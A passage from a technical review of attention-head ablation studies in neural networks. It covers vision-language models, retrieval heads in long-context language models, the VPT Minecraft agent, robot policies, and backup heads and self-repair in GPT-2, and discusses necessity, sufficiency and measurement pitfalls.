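In *Unveiling Visual Perception in Language Models*, Bi, Guo and colleagues (2024) scored heads by their attention to the whole picture, and gave higher scores to heads with concentrated attention and heads in early layers. They divided each model into three stages of equal depth and removed either the 20 highest-scoring heads of a stage or 20 random heads from it. The table shows how many percentage points LLaVA-1.6 lost on three tests: MMBench, a broad test of visual understanding; POPE, a test of whether the model can tell if an object is present; and Q-Bench, which covers basic visual properties.

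| Stage | 20 highest-scoring heads removed | 20 random heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 27.9 / 29.7 / 19.7 | 3.2 / 2.3 / 1.8 |
| Middle | 11.0 / 10.6 / 11.6 | 0.5 / 1.6 / 1.2 |
| Late | 4.4 / 1.4 / 0.3 | 0.6 / 1.2 / 0.2 |

Another table in the paper lists nearly the same early-stage losses for LLaVA-1.5, so the model names may be switched in one of the tables. The contrast with random heads is large for both models. Depth alone cannot explain it, because the random heads come from the same stage. In the early and middle stages, heads that attend to the picture clearly matter more than other heads in the same stage.

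It is less clear that removing these heads damages only vision. POPE consists of yes/no questions, so guessing gives about 50 per cent accuracy. After Bi and colleagues removed the top 30 early heads, accuracy was about 19 per cent in one model and 30 per cent in the other, presumably because the models had stopped giving usable answers to many questions. Testing the models on questions without pictures would help distinguish a loss of vision from a general breakdown.

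Sun and colleagues chose heads by how much they attend to the relevant object itself, using the score $s_h$. They removed the 5, 10, 20 or 30 highest-scoring heads from two vision-language models, Qwen3-VL-4B and LLaVA-OneVision, and tested them on MMLongBench, which requires combining evidence from long documents. For comparison, they removed equal numbers of random heads and of the lowest-scoring heads. Removing the highest-scoring heads lowered performance considerably, while removing the lowest-scoring ones had little effect.

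The same heads tend to attend to the relevant object across different kinds of material. Sun and colleagues scored the heads of Qwen3-VL-4B on photographs, videos, illustrated documents and MMLongBench, and the rankings correlated at 0.79 to 0.92. About 30 heads were in the top 5 per cent on all four. Heads chosen by attention to the whole picture were spread much more widely through the network.

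Sun and colleagues conclude that the object-attending heads are necessary and not redundant. The removal results support this for the group as a whole, since the remaining heads could not make up for its loss. The results do not show that each head in the group is needed, because several may do the same job. The pattern may also differ between models. In InternVL3.5, heads with high scores appear at nearly every depth, but the removal experiments did not include this model.

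### Heads ranked by their effect

Two studies from 2026 ranked heads by causal effect instead of attention. Their rankings are what a retention experiment would need for its third comparison set. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* starts from pairs of pictures, one with an object and one from which an image editing program has erased it. The researchers copied the output of one head at a time from the intact picture's run into the other run and measured how much of the lost performance came back:

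$$\text{MF} = \frac{P_{\text{erased}} - P_{\text{patched}}}{P_{\text{erased}} - P_{\text{intact}}}$$

$P$ is the model's perplexity on the correct answer, which is lower when the model assigns that answer a higher probability. MF is 1 for a head that restores everything and 0 for one that restores nothing. The researchers calculated MF from 50 images, once for naming the object and once for drawing a box around it. They then zeroed more and more heads in order of MF.

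Removing the heads ranked highest for naming also made the models much worse at drawing boxes. The researchers infer that the models first identify an object and then locate it, with largely separate heads for the two tasks. But in LLaVA-7B, the top 50 heads for naming and the top 50 for drawing boxes share 20, while two random sets of 50 from the model's 1,024 heads would share only two or three. Some of the loss in drawing boxes could therefore come from removing heads that do both jobs.

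Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Isn't Knowing*, applied the same design to spatial relations, such as whether one object is behind another. Removing the heads ranked highest for either task, judging relations or locating objects, lowered performance on that task most, which is good evidence of some specialisation. Removing the localisation heads also greatly lowered accuracy on relations. Only three to seven heads are in the top 50 for both tasks, so shared heads are a less likely explanation for this drop, and the two tasks probably use some of the same intermediate results.

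For comparison, both studies removed heads whose measured effect was near zero, rather than random heads. Liu and colleagues also removed the heads with the most negative MF, whose outputs had made the correct answer less likely when copied into the other run. Performance declined gradually when these heads were removed, though it should have improved if they were harmful. A head's output can disrupt a run it does not fit and still be useful in the run that produced it.

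The studies also blocked attention to the object in all heads of a group of layers, leaving the heads otherwise intact. In LLaVA, this harmed localisation most in the early and middle layers. When Liu and colleagues blocked it in every layer of LLaVA-1.5-13B, localisation fell almost to zero and accuracy on relations fell towards chance. Attention to the object is therefore necessary for both tasks, but the experiment does not show which heads are responsible.

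In another experiment, Liu and colleagues replaced the tokens of one of the two objects with an average image token. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, accuracy in locating that object fell from 84.5 to 19.6 per cent, but accuracy on relations fell only from 96.1 to 94.8 per cent. When they also replaced the tokens immediately around the object, accuracy on relations fell to 89.7 per cent. A region of average tokens may still show roughly where the object was, and its surroundings provide further clues. For a spatial question, then, it may be worth marking more than the object's own patches as relevant, and keeping heads that attend to those other tokens too.

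### Running a network on a few heads

None of these vision-language experiments removes everything except the heads that attend to the object. Sun and colleagues come closest. They use the concentration of object attention in a few heads to speed up a model, and report that it runs considerably faster while maintaining its performance. This would show that those heads are sufficient only if the others contributed nothing during the test, and a faster model may still run its other heads on a reduced set of tokens.

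An older experiment on text kept only a few heads, but chose them by their contribution to the prediction. *Self-Attention Attribution* (2020) reports that BERT, with only 10 per cent of its heads left, classified about 60 per cent of MultiNLI sentence pairs correctly. When the same number of heads was chosen by Michel and colleagues' gradient score $I_h$, accuracy was about 40 per cent, not far above the 33 per cent expected from guessing among three answers. The choice of heads makes a large difference when so few remain. Researchers have also chosen small circuits of GPT-2 by their effects and run them in isolation.

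The evidence is therefore much stronger that object-attending heads are necessary than that they are sufficient. In a test that kept only these heads, a comparison with random sets would matter because the six-head circuit in the jet classifier performed well alone, but so did some random sets of six.

### Prompt-reading heads in an image generator

In the image generator Qwen-Image, a head's attention to the meaningful tokens is a poor guide to its importance, even though one would expect the heads that connect the picture to the prompt's words to determine what the picture shows. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen-Image in *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers*. The model has 1,440 attention heads and turns random noise into a picture over a series of steps. Its input contains the words of the user's prompt, followed by five template tokens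 that mark the end of a chat message and are the same for every prompt.

Li and colleagues generated an image of an apple and one of a banana, then copied the queries, keys and values of individual heads from the banana run into the apple run. When they started with the heads that attend most to the prompt's words, the picture drifted towards a portrait of a person instead of a banana. The model also produces such a portrait when the prompt is empty. When they started with the heads that attend least to those words, copying about 18 per cent of all heads turned the apple into a banana.

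In further tests, blocking the template tokens' attention to the prompt left the apple intact, but blocking their attention to the picture's tokens in the first two layers erased it. Li and colleagues conclude that the prompt's meaning passes to the picture's tokens in the first layer, and from them to the template tokens in the second. In later layers, the picture's tokens get this information mainly from the template tokens. Heads that attend to apparently meaningless tokens can therefore carry the object's identity.

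Li and colleagues then removed the heads that attend most to the prompt's words. They measured accuracy with GenEval, which checks whether a picture contains what the prompt describes. They measured picture quality with a score that predicts human preferences.

| Heads removed | Chosen by | GenEval accuracy (%) | Preference score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 76.1 | 9.56 |
| 216 | Attention to prompt words | 75.8 | 9.47 |
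| 288 | Attention to prompt words | 75.5 | 9.29 |
| 288 | Attention to template tokens | 69.6 | 8.03 |
| 288 | Random choice | 51.3 | 4.86 |
| 360 | Attention to prompt words | 74.7 | 8.76 |

Removing the quarter of heads that attended most to the words naming the object lowered accuracy by only 1.4 percentage points. Li and colleagues call these heads causally inert, but that is too strong, because they removed them only during the last 80 per cent of the steps. They kept every head in the early steps because the model settles on the object then and is more sensitive to removal. The prompt's meaning also has to reach the image somehow, and by their own account it does so through attention to the prompt in the first layer. The experiment shows that these heads contribute little to the choice of object once the image has begun to form. The falling preference score suggests that they still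 have some effect on image quality.

The comparison with random removal also needs care. Some heads attend almost entirely from one part of the picture to another, and removing even a small fraction of them breaks the picture into incoherent patches. A random fifth of the heads will include many of these. A head that attends heavily to the prompt has less attention left for the picture, so removing the heads that attend most to the prompt tends to leave these picture heads in place. Random removal can therefore do far more damage than removing the chosen heads. Similarly, in the pattern-continuing language models, the heads that attended to the unique item mattered less than random ones. In some models trained on biological data, removing the heads chosen by attention changes nothing.

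### Retrieval heads in long documents

In language models, the counterpart of an object-attending head is a retrieval head, which attends to the needed passage in a long document. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) identified such heads with the needle-in-a-haystack test. They inserted a sentence, the needle, into a long unrelated text and asked a question that only this sentence answers. One needle was that the best way to enjoy San Francisco in good weather is to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park.

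A head copies a token if it gives its largest weight to that token in the needle at the moment the model writes the same token. The retrieval score is the share of the needle's tokens that the head copies:

$$\text{retrieval score}(h) = \frac{|g_h|}{|k|}$$

Here $g_h$ is the set of needle tokens that head $h$ copies and $k$ is the set of all tokens in the needle. This criterion is stricter than attention alone because the token the head attends to must match the token the model generates. Wu and colleagues averaged the score over about 600 tests per model and called a head a retrieval head if it scored above 0.1. In models from four families, only 3 to 6 per cent of heads did.

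With its top 20 retrieval heads removed, a version of Llama-2-7B adapted to long texts scored 63.6 per cent on the needle test, compared with 94.7 per cent when 20 random heads were removed instead. The top 20 are therefore important but not strictly necessary, since the model still found the needle in most cases. Removing more than 50 retrieval heads, about 5 per cent of all heads, brought performance below half.

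As more heads were removed, the model's answers often became incomplete before they became wrong. For example, an answer could mention Dolores Park but leave out the sandwich. Twelve heads in this model were active on every needle, while others responded only to certain phrases. This looks more like the ADDER gate, in which each head contributes part of the result, than a set of complete copies. The function is therefore confined to a small group of heads but distributed among them.

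Wu and colleagues also tested another model, Mistral-7B, on questions about recent news articles. Its score for overlap with the correct answers was 47.5 without 50 retrieval heads and 32.3 without 100, but stayed between 55 and 57 when they removed the same numbers of random heads. Removing random heads did much more harm on school mathematics problems solved step by step. Accuracy fell from 45.1 per cent to 21.3 without 100 random heads and to 2.0 without 100 retrieval heads, so more than half of the loss could come from removing that many heads of any kind. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* reports a similar pattern for Qwen2.5-7B. Its average accuracy on mathematics in four languages fell from 24.7 per cent to 13.1 without 50 random heads and to 4.2 without 50 retrieval heads.

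Later work has questioned how to select retrieval heads. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out that a score based on exact copying can miss heads that find a passage by its meaning, for instance when the model paraphrases it. The alternative is to measure attention from the question to the relevant passage. Sun and colleagues extended this measure to images with $s_h$. Newer models may also have seen the needle test in training, since it dates from 2023. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) therefore uses newly generated random strings as needles, which a model cannot have memorised.

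*SEAL* (2025) describes removing one head at a time from LongChat-7B, which had to find numbers of up to five digits in a long text. Some removals lowered accuracy by around 20 per cent or more, and others raised it by about as much. The effects were consistent across two lengths of text, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. Retrieval in this model evidently depends on some individual heads, while others interfere with it.

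Retrieval heads also matter when the document contains pictures. *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026) identifies these heads using needles hidden in long mixtures of text and images, then removes the heads and tests the model on different material. Scores fell from 48.2 to 5.7 per cent on questions about long documents and from 71.2 to 8.9 per cent on questions about slides. Removing random heads did far less damage. On four reasoning tests, removing the retrieval heads lowered accuracy by an average of 24.3 points when the model answered directly and 38.8 points when it reasoned step by step. Step-by-step reasoning may suffer more because the model has to keep referring back to the question and its own earlier steps, as Wu and colleagues suggested for text.

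The most recent extension, to speech and video, is *A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads* (2026). It finds that models adapted to these inputs largely keep the retrieval heads of the language or vision-language models they were built from, and that removing these heads severely disrupts retrieval from audio and video. Fewer than 2 per cent of all heads serve every type of input, and removing only these also substantially impairs broader reasoning. This could be because reasoning depends on retrieval or because these heads also have other functions. Wu and colleagues tested general knowledge questions, which need no retrieval, and found that removing retrieval heads hardly affected Mistral-7B's performance when it answered without writing out its reasoning. This favours a specific role in retrieval.

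In *Different Heads, Same Fragile Tasks*, Anand, Ilanyan and colleagues asked whether each retrieval task has its own heads. They tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on eight tasks that involve finding facts in company filings. Within a model, removing the heads found with one task generally harmed performance on the others too, so the tasks seem to share heads. However, removing the heads found with a given task was not consistently damaging across models.

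Almost all of this evidence concerns necessity, but Wu and colleagues proposed an application that would come close to a retention test. Language models store the keys and values of earlier tokens, and in Llama-2-7B this takes more than 50 gigabytes of memory for a text of 100,000 tokens. Wu and colleagues suggested keeping the keys and values for the retrieval heads and pruning them for the others. If the model still found the needle, the retrieval heads would be sufficient for reaching distant text, though the other heads could still process nearby words.

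## A Minecraft-playing agent: effects on single actions and on the whole task

A game-playing agent takes thousands of actions in a row, and each action changes what it sees next. Researchers can therefore measure how removing a head affects either a single action or the whole task. For one head of VPT, OpenAI's Minecraft agent, the two measurements gave different results.

### What the heads attend to

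VPT (Video PreTraining) learned from 70,000 hours of video of people playing Minecraft, and then by trial and error. Its task is to make a diamond pickaxe, which requires many steps, from chopping wood to mining iron and diamonds. Successful attempts take 3 to 10 minutes. Twenty times per second, VPT receives an image of the game, assigns probabilities to keyboard and mouse actions, and samples the next action from them. Its four attention layers, with 16 heads each, connect the current frame with earlier ones, going back 128 frames, or 6.4 seconds.

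Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability in Action*, plotted the attention of all 64 heads to find out how an agent with such a short memory keeps track of a long task. At every moment, some heads attended to the last three or four frames, while others attended to a few key frames further back, such as when a block of dirt broke or a message about a new stone pickaxe appeared. Jucys and colleagues suggest that the key frames help VPT recognise which stage of the task it has reached, but they call this speculative.

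Jucys and colleagues number layers and heads from zero, so head 0.9 is the tenth head of the first layer. It attends to the previous frame, except when the inventory menu opens or closes. Head 1.2 attends mostly to every fourth frame. This pattern persisted when they showed VPT the same image 1,000 times, so it does not depend on movement in the picture, such as the four-frame cycle in which VPT's arm swings when it attacks.

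### One head, two measures

Joseph, Zholus and colleagues (2023), in *Mining the Diamond Miner*, replaced the output of one VPT attention head at a time with its average. Replacing head 0.9 significantly changed the difference between VPT's scores for attacking and not attacking. Attacking is essential to the agent's tasks because Minecraft players also chop wood and mine stone this way. Yet VPT completed its tasks about as well as before.

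These results are compatible. A change in the scores may be too small to affect which action VPT takes, especially since the probability of attacking a tree directly in front of it is often above 99.99 per cent. Other heads may also supply the same information. And if VPT misses a swing, it can try again a twentieth of a second later. Head 0.9 influences the decision to attack, but the agent does not need it to complete the task.

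### Removing one output value at a time

Jucys and colleagues looked for smaller parts of the network that influence VPT's actions. They recorded 300 frames in which VPT runs towards a villager standing under tree leaves, apparently mistakes the villager for a tree trunk, punches it, and then looks up to chop the logs above. They then fed these frames back into the network, so its input stayed the same whatever they changed inside it.

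Each head outputs 128 numbers. Jucys and colleagues set one number to zero, recorded the action probabilities, then restored it before moving on to the next. With 64 heads, this makes 8,192 removals per frame and about 2.5 million for the whole recording. Each removal cancels only a small part of one head's output in a single frame, so it is a much weaker intervention than removing the whole head.

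For each frame, they reported the largest change in the probability of attacking. This change was sizeable only when VPT was uncertain whether to attack, and none of the 8,192 removals made a visible difference when the probability was close to 0 or 100 per cent. In a frame they examined more closely, the most influential outputs in the first layer belonged to head 0.9. This agrees with Joseph and colleagues' result, although the two studies used different replacement values and removed different amounts.

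### Why a confident choice hides damage

The effect of a removal on a probability depends on how high the probability was to begin with. Let $p$ be the probability of attacking. Its log odds are

$$z = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \text{and for small changes} \qquad \Delta p \approx p(1-p)\,\Delta z$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest at $p = 0.5$ and almost zero when $p$ is close to 0 or 1. The table shows the effect of a removal that lowers the log odds by 1 in each case.

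| Probability before | Probability after | Change in percentage points | Change in $\ln p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.00004 | −0.006 | −1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.27 | −23 | −0.62 |
| 0.9999 | 0.9997 | −0.017 | −0.0002 |

A change in log odds that noticeably shifts the probability of an action when VPT gives it close to even odds will barely shift it when VPT is already confident. Accuracy similarly fails to register changes when a network is far from the threshold between a right and a wrong answer.

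Jucys and colleagues rejected this explanation because a plot of log probabilities looked almost the same as the plot of probabilities. But the last column of the table shows that log probabilities also hardly change when $p$ is close to 1. They are more sensitive when $p$ is close to 0, and there the plot of log probabilities showed some effects that were not visible in the plot of probabilities. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that log probabilities level off in this way, and prefer the difference between the scores of two answers. For attacking and not attacking, this difference is the log odds. A plot of the log odds would show whether the removals really have less effect when VPT is confident.

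When VPT is confident, removing one output at a time can fail to reveal a function distributed across several outputs. Suppose the probability of attacking is 99.99 per cent, and ten outputs each contribute 1 to the log odds, with their contributions adding up. Removing any one of them would lower the probability only to 99.97 per cent, so VPT would almost certainly still attack. Removing all ten would lower it to 31 per cent.

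### Why success rates are expensive to compare

Measuring success on the whole task avoids this problem but requires many episodes, because VPT's random actions can lead to different outcomes from the same starting point. Jucys and colleagues placed VPT at an equal distance from two villagers about 100 times. It went to each roughly half the time, but occasionally ran past both, and once it turned round and left. In another test, they gave VPT enough logs to make a crafting table. On the first attempt it threw the logs away and went to look for trees, which didn't happen again for more than 500 episodes. If they had removed a head before that first attempt, they might easily have blamed the removal for the failure.

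VPT obtains an iron pickaxe in about 80 per cent of episodes, diamonds in 20 per cent and a diamond pickaxe in only 2 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change in a success rate from $p_1$ to $p_2$, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, a researcher needs roughly this many episodes with the head and as many again without it:

$$n \approx 7.84\;\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

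Detecting a fall from 20 to 15 per cent takes about 900 episodes of each kind, and detecting a fall from 2 to 1 per cent takes about 2,300. Each episode uses about 15 minutes of processor time, so testing all 64 heads for a fall from 20 to 15 per cent would take more than 14,000 hours. This is why Jucys and colleagues measured action probabilities instead. Because so many episodes are needed, a finding of no marked effect on performance, such as Joseph and colleagues', may not rule out a modest loss.

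Success rates cannot be calculated from action probabilities alone. Even a three-minute task involves 3,600 actions. Removing a head might add a 1 in 1,000 chance of a mistake to each action. If those mistakes were fatal, about 97 per cent of otherwise successful episodes would fail, but if VPT could correct them all, its success rate would hardly change.

A preliminary experiment suggests that some uncertain actions matter to the task. When Jucys and colleagues blocked every attack to which VPT assigned a probability below 99 per cent, it did not attack the villager and still made a wooden pickaxe, but then got stuck trying to dig through grass.

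### Wiping the memory

Removing one head or one output did little visible damage to VPT's play, but denying all its heads access to earlier frames severely impaired it. When Jucys and colleagues reset the memory at every step, so that VPT received only the current frame, it barely managed to reach a tree and chop a single log, and it never crafted anything.

Only attention carries information from earlier frames to the current one, so the heads together must do something essential. The small effects of removing single heads are therefore better explained by redundancy, by a function distributed among many heads, or by an insensitive measure. Some of the damage may also come from the reset itself, since VPT's memory is normally empty only at the start of an episode.

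A milder intervention filled the memory with useless images by replacing 128 consecutive frames with plain red. After the red frames, the probability of attacking returned to nearly 100 per cent within a few frames, but the camera-movement probabilities, which were less certain, took much longer to recover. VPT was already facing a tree, so it may not have needed its memory to decide to attack.

### Other versions of the agent

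Jucys and colleagues studied only one trained copy of VPT, and compare themselves to a biology lab with a single rat. They removed outputs only one at a time, and suggest removing connections between heads as a next step.

*MultiSTEVE-1s*, presented in 2026, addresses the first limitation with 140 versions of VPT further trained to follow instructions. Several heads kept their known roles, but how strongly they attended to the same important frame varied considerably. The agents were similarly capable at familiar tasks, but in one unfamiliar setting, one agent killed villagers less than 5 per cent of the time and another nearly 50 per cent. All 140 started from the same trained network, so the shared roles do not show that a VPT trained from scratch would develop the same heads.

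### Chess networks

Researchers have also removed heads from chess-playing networks, but mainly to study single moves. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) identifies one head, L12H12, that appears crucial for looking ahead. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats earlier tests of heads that carry information from the square of a future move back to the square of the current move. It measures how far the log odds of the correct move fall, which can reveal an effect even when that move has a low probability. These results do not show whether the network would lose more games without these heads.

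### Robot policies

Robot studies now test head removal on whole tasks, at a scale that was impractical for VPT. In *Targeted Adaptation of World-Action Models via Interaction and Motion Heads*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied models that predict future video along with a robot's movements. They looked for Motion Heads, whose attention from one frame to the next follows movement in the scene, and Next-Interaction Heads, which respond more to the place where the robot will next grasp or release something than to several control locations.

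Their main model, Zero-WAM, has 720 heads that process video. Zhu and colleagues zeroed selected heads and ran 1,800 simulated episodes for each condition, across six tasks the model had not been fine-tuned on. The model succeeded in 57.9 per cent of episodes when intact, 53.9 per cent without 24 random heads and 40.6 per cent without 24 Next-Interaction Heads. Removing the Next-Interaction Heads reduced success at placing an empty cup only from 91.3 to 90.3 per cent, but reduced success at stacking three blocks from 11.3 to 0.3 per cent.

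Removing Motion Heads had a much larger effect in Zero-WAM, but not in every model. The table shows success rates as percentages. Zhu and colleagues removed 48 heads from each of the first three models in the table, 18 from OpenWAM-α, and 19 from Cosmos3-Edge.

| Model | Intact | Random heads removed | Motion Heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-WAM | 57.9 | 47.4 | 0.9 |
| Fast-WAM | 91.9 | 91.8 | 90.5 |
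| Motus | 88.7 | 85.0 | 75.8 |
| OpenWAM-α | 99.3 | 99.4 | 98.5 |
| Cosmos3-Edge | 98.0 | 96.6 | 37.5 |

Zhu and colleagues attribute these differences to how the models use predicted video. Fast-WAM does not predict future frames when it controls the robot, so its Motion Heads have no sequence of frames to connect. OpenWAM-α does predict them, but it carries out only 10 of its 32 planned actions before it takes a new observation and replans, which limits how far errors can build up. Motus and Cosmos3-Edge carry out their whole plan before taking a new observation. VPT receives a new observation after every action, so it has even more opportunity to correct mistakes.

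However, OpenWAM-α's actions also draw directly on the current image, so frequent replanning may not be the main reason for its resilience. Changing how often a single model replans, with and without its Motion Heads, would distinguish between the two explanations.

Effects on the first action can be a good guide to the whole task. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) tested which layers carry information about the scene and the instruction to the part of a model that controls movement. At the first step of an episode, the researchers inserted activations from a run with a different target into one of these connections. In the model MolmoBot, doing this at layer 24 alone moved the planned path more than halfway towards the other target. The researchers then trained a version with connections only in layers 23 to 25. It succeeded in 46.7 per cent of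 3,000 episodes, compared with 46.9 per cent for the original with all 36 connections. After equal amounts of further training, a version that kept only layer 24 scored 44.5 per cent and one that kept only layer 12 scored 17.8 per cent. Because the reduced versions were trained without the other connections, their scores do not show how the original model would perform if those connections were simply removed, but the test on the first action did identify a useful layer.

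The same researchers limited π0.5, the robot policy with the target-tracking head, to 3 of its 18 connections on a real robot. The limited policy succeeded in 67 of 100 trials, against 64 for the original, a difference that chance could easily explain. But its successful trials took an average of 26.5 seconds across the tasks, instead of 34.9, so the robot behaved differently in a way that the success rate did not measure.

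In *Let It Be Simple* (2026), a test on single actions missed a serious problem. A robot policy that received no information about the position of its own arm matched recorded demonstrations about as accurately as the full policy, step by step, but often failed when it had to control the robot itself. When the researchers restarted failed episodes from just before or during the grasp, the full policy completed more than 90 per cent of them, and the policy without arm information only 5.6 per cent. They had removed an input instead of a head, but removing a head could cause the same problem if the agent needs it only to recover from its own mistakes, which recorded demonstrations may seldom contain.

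## Backup heads in GPT-2 and other language models

When removing a head makes little difference, other heads may have made up for the loss. Researchers have observed this in GPT-2 small on one task. Three heads normally supply the answer, but removing all three reduces the model's preference for the right answer by only about 5 per cent, because other heads take over.

### Who received the drink?

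Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small continues sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. They measured how far the logit of the correct name exceeds that of the other name. A logit is the score a model gives to a possible next word before softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Over 100,000 sentences, the correct name's logit was 3.56 higher on average, and a difference of that size makes the correct name about 35 times as probable as the other. The correct name had the higher logit in 99.3 per cent of cases.

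A simple procedure solves the task: find the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one left. Wang and colleagues identified 26 heads that carry out this procedure. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has appeared before. Four heads in the eighth and ninth layers carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it keeps later heads from attending to "John". Three of these later heads, the name movers, therefore attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name to the output. Two others, the negative name movers, lower the score of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that this protects the model from large errors when it is too confident.

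The model's mistakes support this account even with no heads removed. GPT-2 small preferred "John" 23 per cent of the time when an extra sentence repeated "Mary" as well, but only 0.4 per cent of the time when the extra sentence repeated "John" instead.

### Removing the name movers

To remove a head, Wang and colleagues replaced its output with its average output over sentences built from the same template but with three different names. The average still indicates that a name should come next, but not which one. Removing all three name movers reduced the model's lead for the right name by only 5 per cent, although the team had expected it to stop the model from solving the task.

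They then searched again for heads that directly affect the output and found new ones, the eight strongest of which they called backup name movers. In the intact model, four of these closely resembled name movers, two copied both names about equally, one favoured the first "John", and one seemed to copy the subjects of clauses. The remaining heads change what they do after the removal, whereas in the two-head OR gate the second head's output stays the same after the first is removed.

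### Running the circuit alone

Wang and colleagues also ran a retention test, which most of the vision-language studies did not. They kept the 26 heads, each only at the word positions where it plays its role, and replaced all other head outputs with averages. The circuit preserved 87 per cent of the right name's lead over the wrong one. However, the test left much of the network intact, including the MLP layers, which alternate with the attention layers and process each position separately.

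A high score does not show that a circuit is complete. A smaller circuit without the backup heads and the negative name movers came even closer to the model's lead, within 0.1 of it. To detect missing heads, Wang and colleagues removed the same set of heads $K$ from the circuit $C$ and from the whole model $M$, and compared the leads $F$ that remained:

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

If the circuit contains everything the model uses, this gap should be small for every $K$. The smaller circuit fails when $K$ is the set of name movers, because the whole model still has backups that the circuit lacks. The 26-head circuit passed with random sets and whole groups of heads, but it is also incomplete, because a search for the worst case found sets with a gap of up to 3.09, almost as large as the original lead.

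The 87 per cent also depends on how the other heads are replaced. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the test with small changes. Using outputs from single three-name sentences instead of averages lowered the score, as did replacing outputs at every word position. Replacing only the connections outside the circuit, instead of whole head outputs, raised the median well above 100 per cent, so the isolated circuit typically favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. Some variants gave scores below zero for some sentences, where the circuit gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one.

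The score also depends on whether the averaging is done before or after dividing the circuit's lead by the model's. Suppose the model's lead is 4 on one sentence and 1 on another, and the circuit's lead is 2 on both. Dividing the average leads gives 2/2.5, or 80 per cent, while averaging the two percentages, 50 and 200, gives 125 per cent. Wang and colleagues used the first method, and Miller and colleagues found that the second gives substantially higher scores. Scores also varied widely between sentences, so a circuit that matches the model on average may match it poorly on many of them.

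Miller and colleagues conclude that the values used to replace the removed outputs partly determine which task the circuit has to perform. If those values are zeros, the circuit has to work out that a name should come next as well as choose the name. Averages from similar sentences preserve the information that a name comes next, so the circuit only has to choose which one.

### Direct and total effect

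A head can raise the score of "Mary" directly, or it can change what later components do. The direct effect of removing a head is the change in the model's output when every other component keeps its original output. Ordinary head removal measures the total effect, which also includes how later components respond.

The direct effect is easy to calculate because the residual stream is a sum. Apart from a final rescaling, the logits are a linear function of that sum, so each component makes its own contribution to them. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the difference between the two effects:

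$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

Here $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the total change in the logit of the correct word, and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the removed head's direct contribution. The same calculation works for the difference between two names' logits. In the following invented example, head A is a name mover, B is a backup, and N lowers the logit of the name that A promotes.

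| Component | Contribution before | Contribution after removing A |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| B | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| N | −1.0 | −0.2 |
| Everything else | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Lead of "Mary" | 3.5 | 2.3 |

Removing A has a direct effect of −3.0 but a total effect of only −1.2, so self-repair is −1.2 − (−3.0) = 1.8. B accounts for 1.0 of this by contributing more, and N for 0.8 by suppressing less. Judged by the total effect, A appears responsible for about a third of the lead, although it contributed 3.0 of the 3.5 in the intact model.

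*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports both kinds of repair in GPT-2 XL. After the ten highest-ranked retrieval heads were removed, the rest of the network restored 0.97 logits. Of this, 0.51 came from backup, in which other heads and MLP layers contributed more, 0.32 from weaker suppression, and 0.14 from the final rescaling. When twenty or more heads were removed, the effect of backup was at least twice as large as that of weaker suppression.

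A head with a direct effect of zero can still influence the answer indirectly, through other heads. The heads that detect the repeated "John" influence the answer mainly through the name movers.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a language model with 7 billion parameters when they removed whole attention layers instead of single heads. The model had to complete 1,209 factual statements, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. McGrath and colleagues removed a layer by replacing its output with its output on other statements, then measured how each later layer's direct contribution to the model's preferred answer changed.

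For most layers and statements, the total effect of removing a layer was smaller than its direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, since later layers also lose an input they may need. In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more, while the other attention layers barely changed.

Late MLP layers also compensated for the loss. In the intact model they lower the score of the preferred answer, but they lower it less when the attention layer that promotes this answer is removed. Around the middle of the network, the two mechanisms together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. Their shares changed with depth, and at layer 23 of 32 almost all the compensation came from the MLP layers. The compensation at that layer explained 92 per cent of the variance in how the later layers' contributions changed.

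Wang and colleagues suspected that backup heads result from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues found backup behaviour in a model trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the only cause. McGrath and colleagues suggest that training may occasionally break a component accidentally, which would favour networks that still work without it, but they did not test this.

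McGrath and colleagues also describe two ways in which a component can have a large direct effect but no total effect. Suppose the component contributes $u$ to the output. In the first case, a later component cancels whatever the first contributes, so the output is 0 whether or not the first is removed. In the second, the later component contributes $u$ only when the first is removed, so the output is always $u$. Removing the first component has no effect on the output in either case, but the component was useful only in the second.

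### Self-repair on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda tested whether self-repair also occurs when a single head is removed from a model processing ordinary text. In several families of models, they replaced one head's output at a time with its output on unrelated text. For each head, they examined the 2 per cent of tokens on which it had the largest direct effect. When they removed heads in the later layers, the components after them partly compensated in many cases.

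Even for a single head, the amount of repair varied widely between tokens. The rest of the network sometimes restored almost none of the head's contribution and sometimes more than all of it, so removing the head improved the prediction on some tokens. For some heads with large direct effects, the size of the direct effect did not predict how much removing the head would change the logit. Rushing and Nanda therefore doubt that self-repair has a single explanation.

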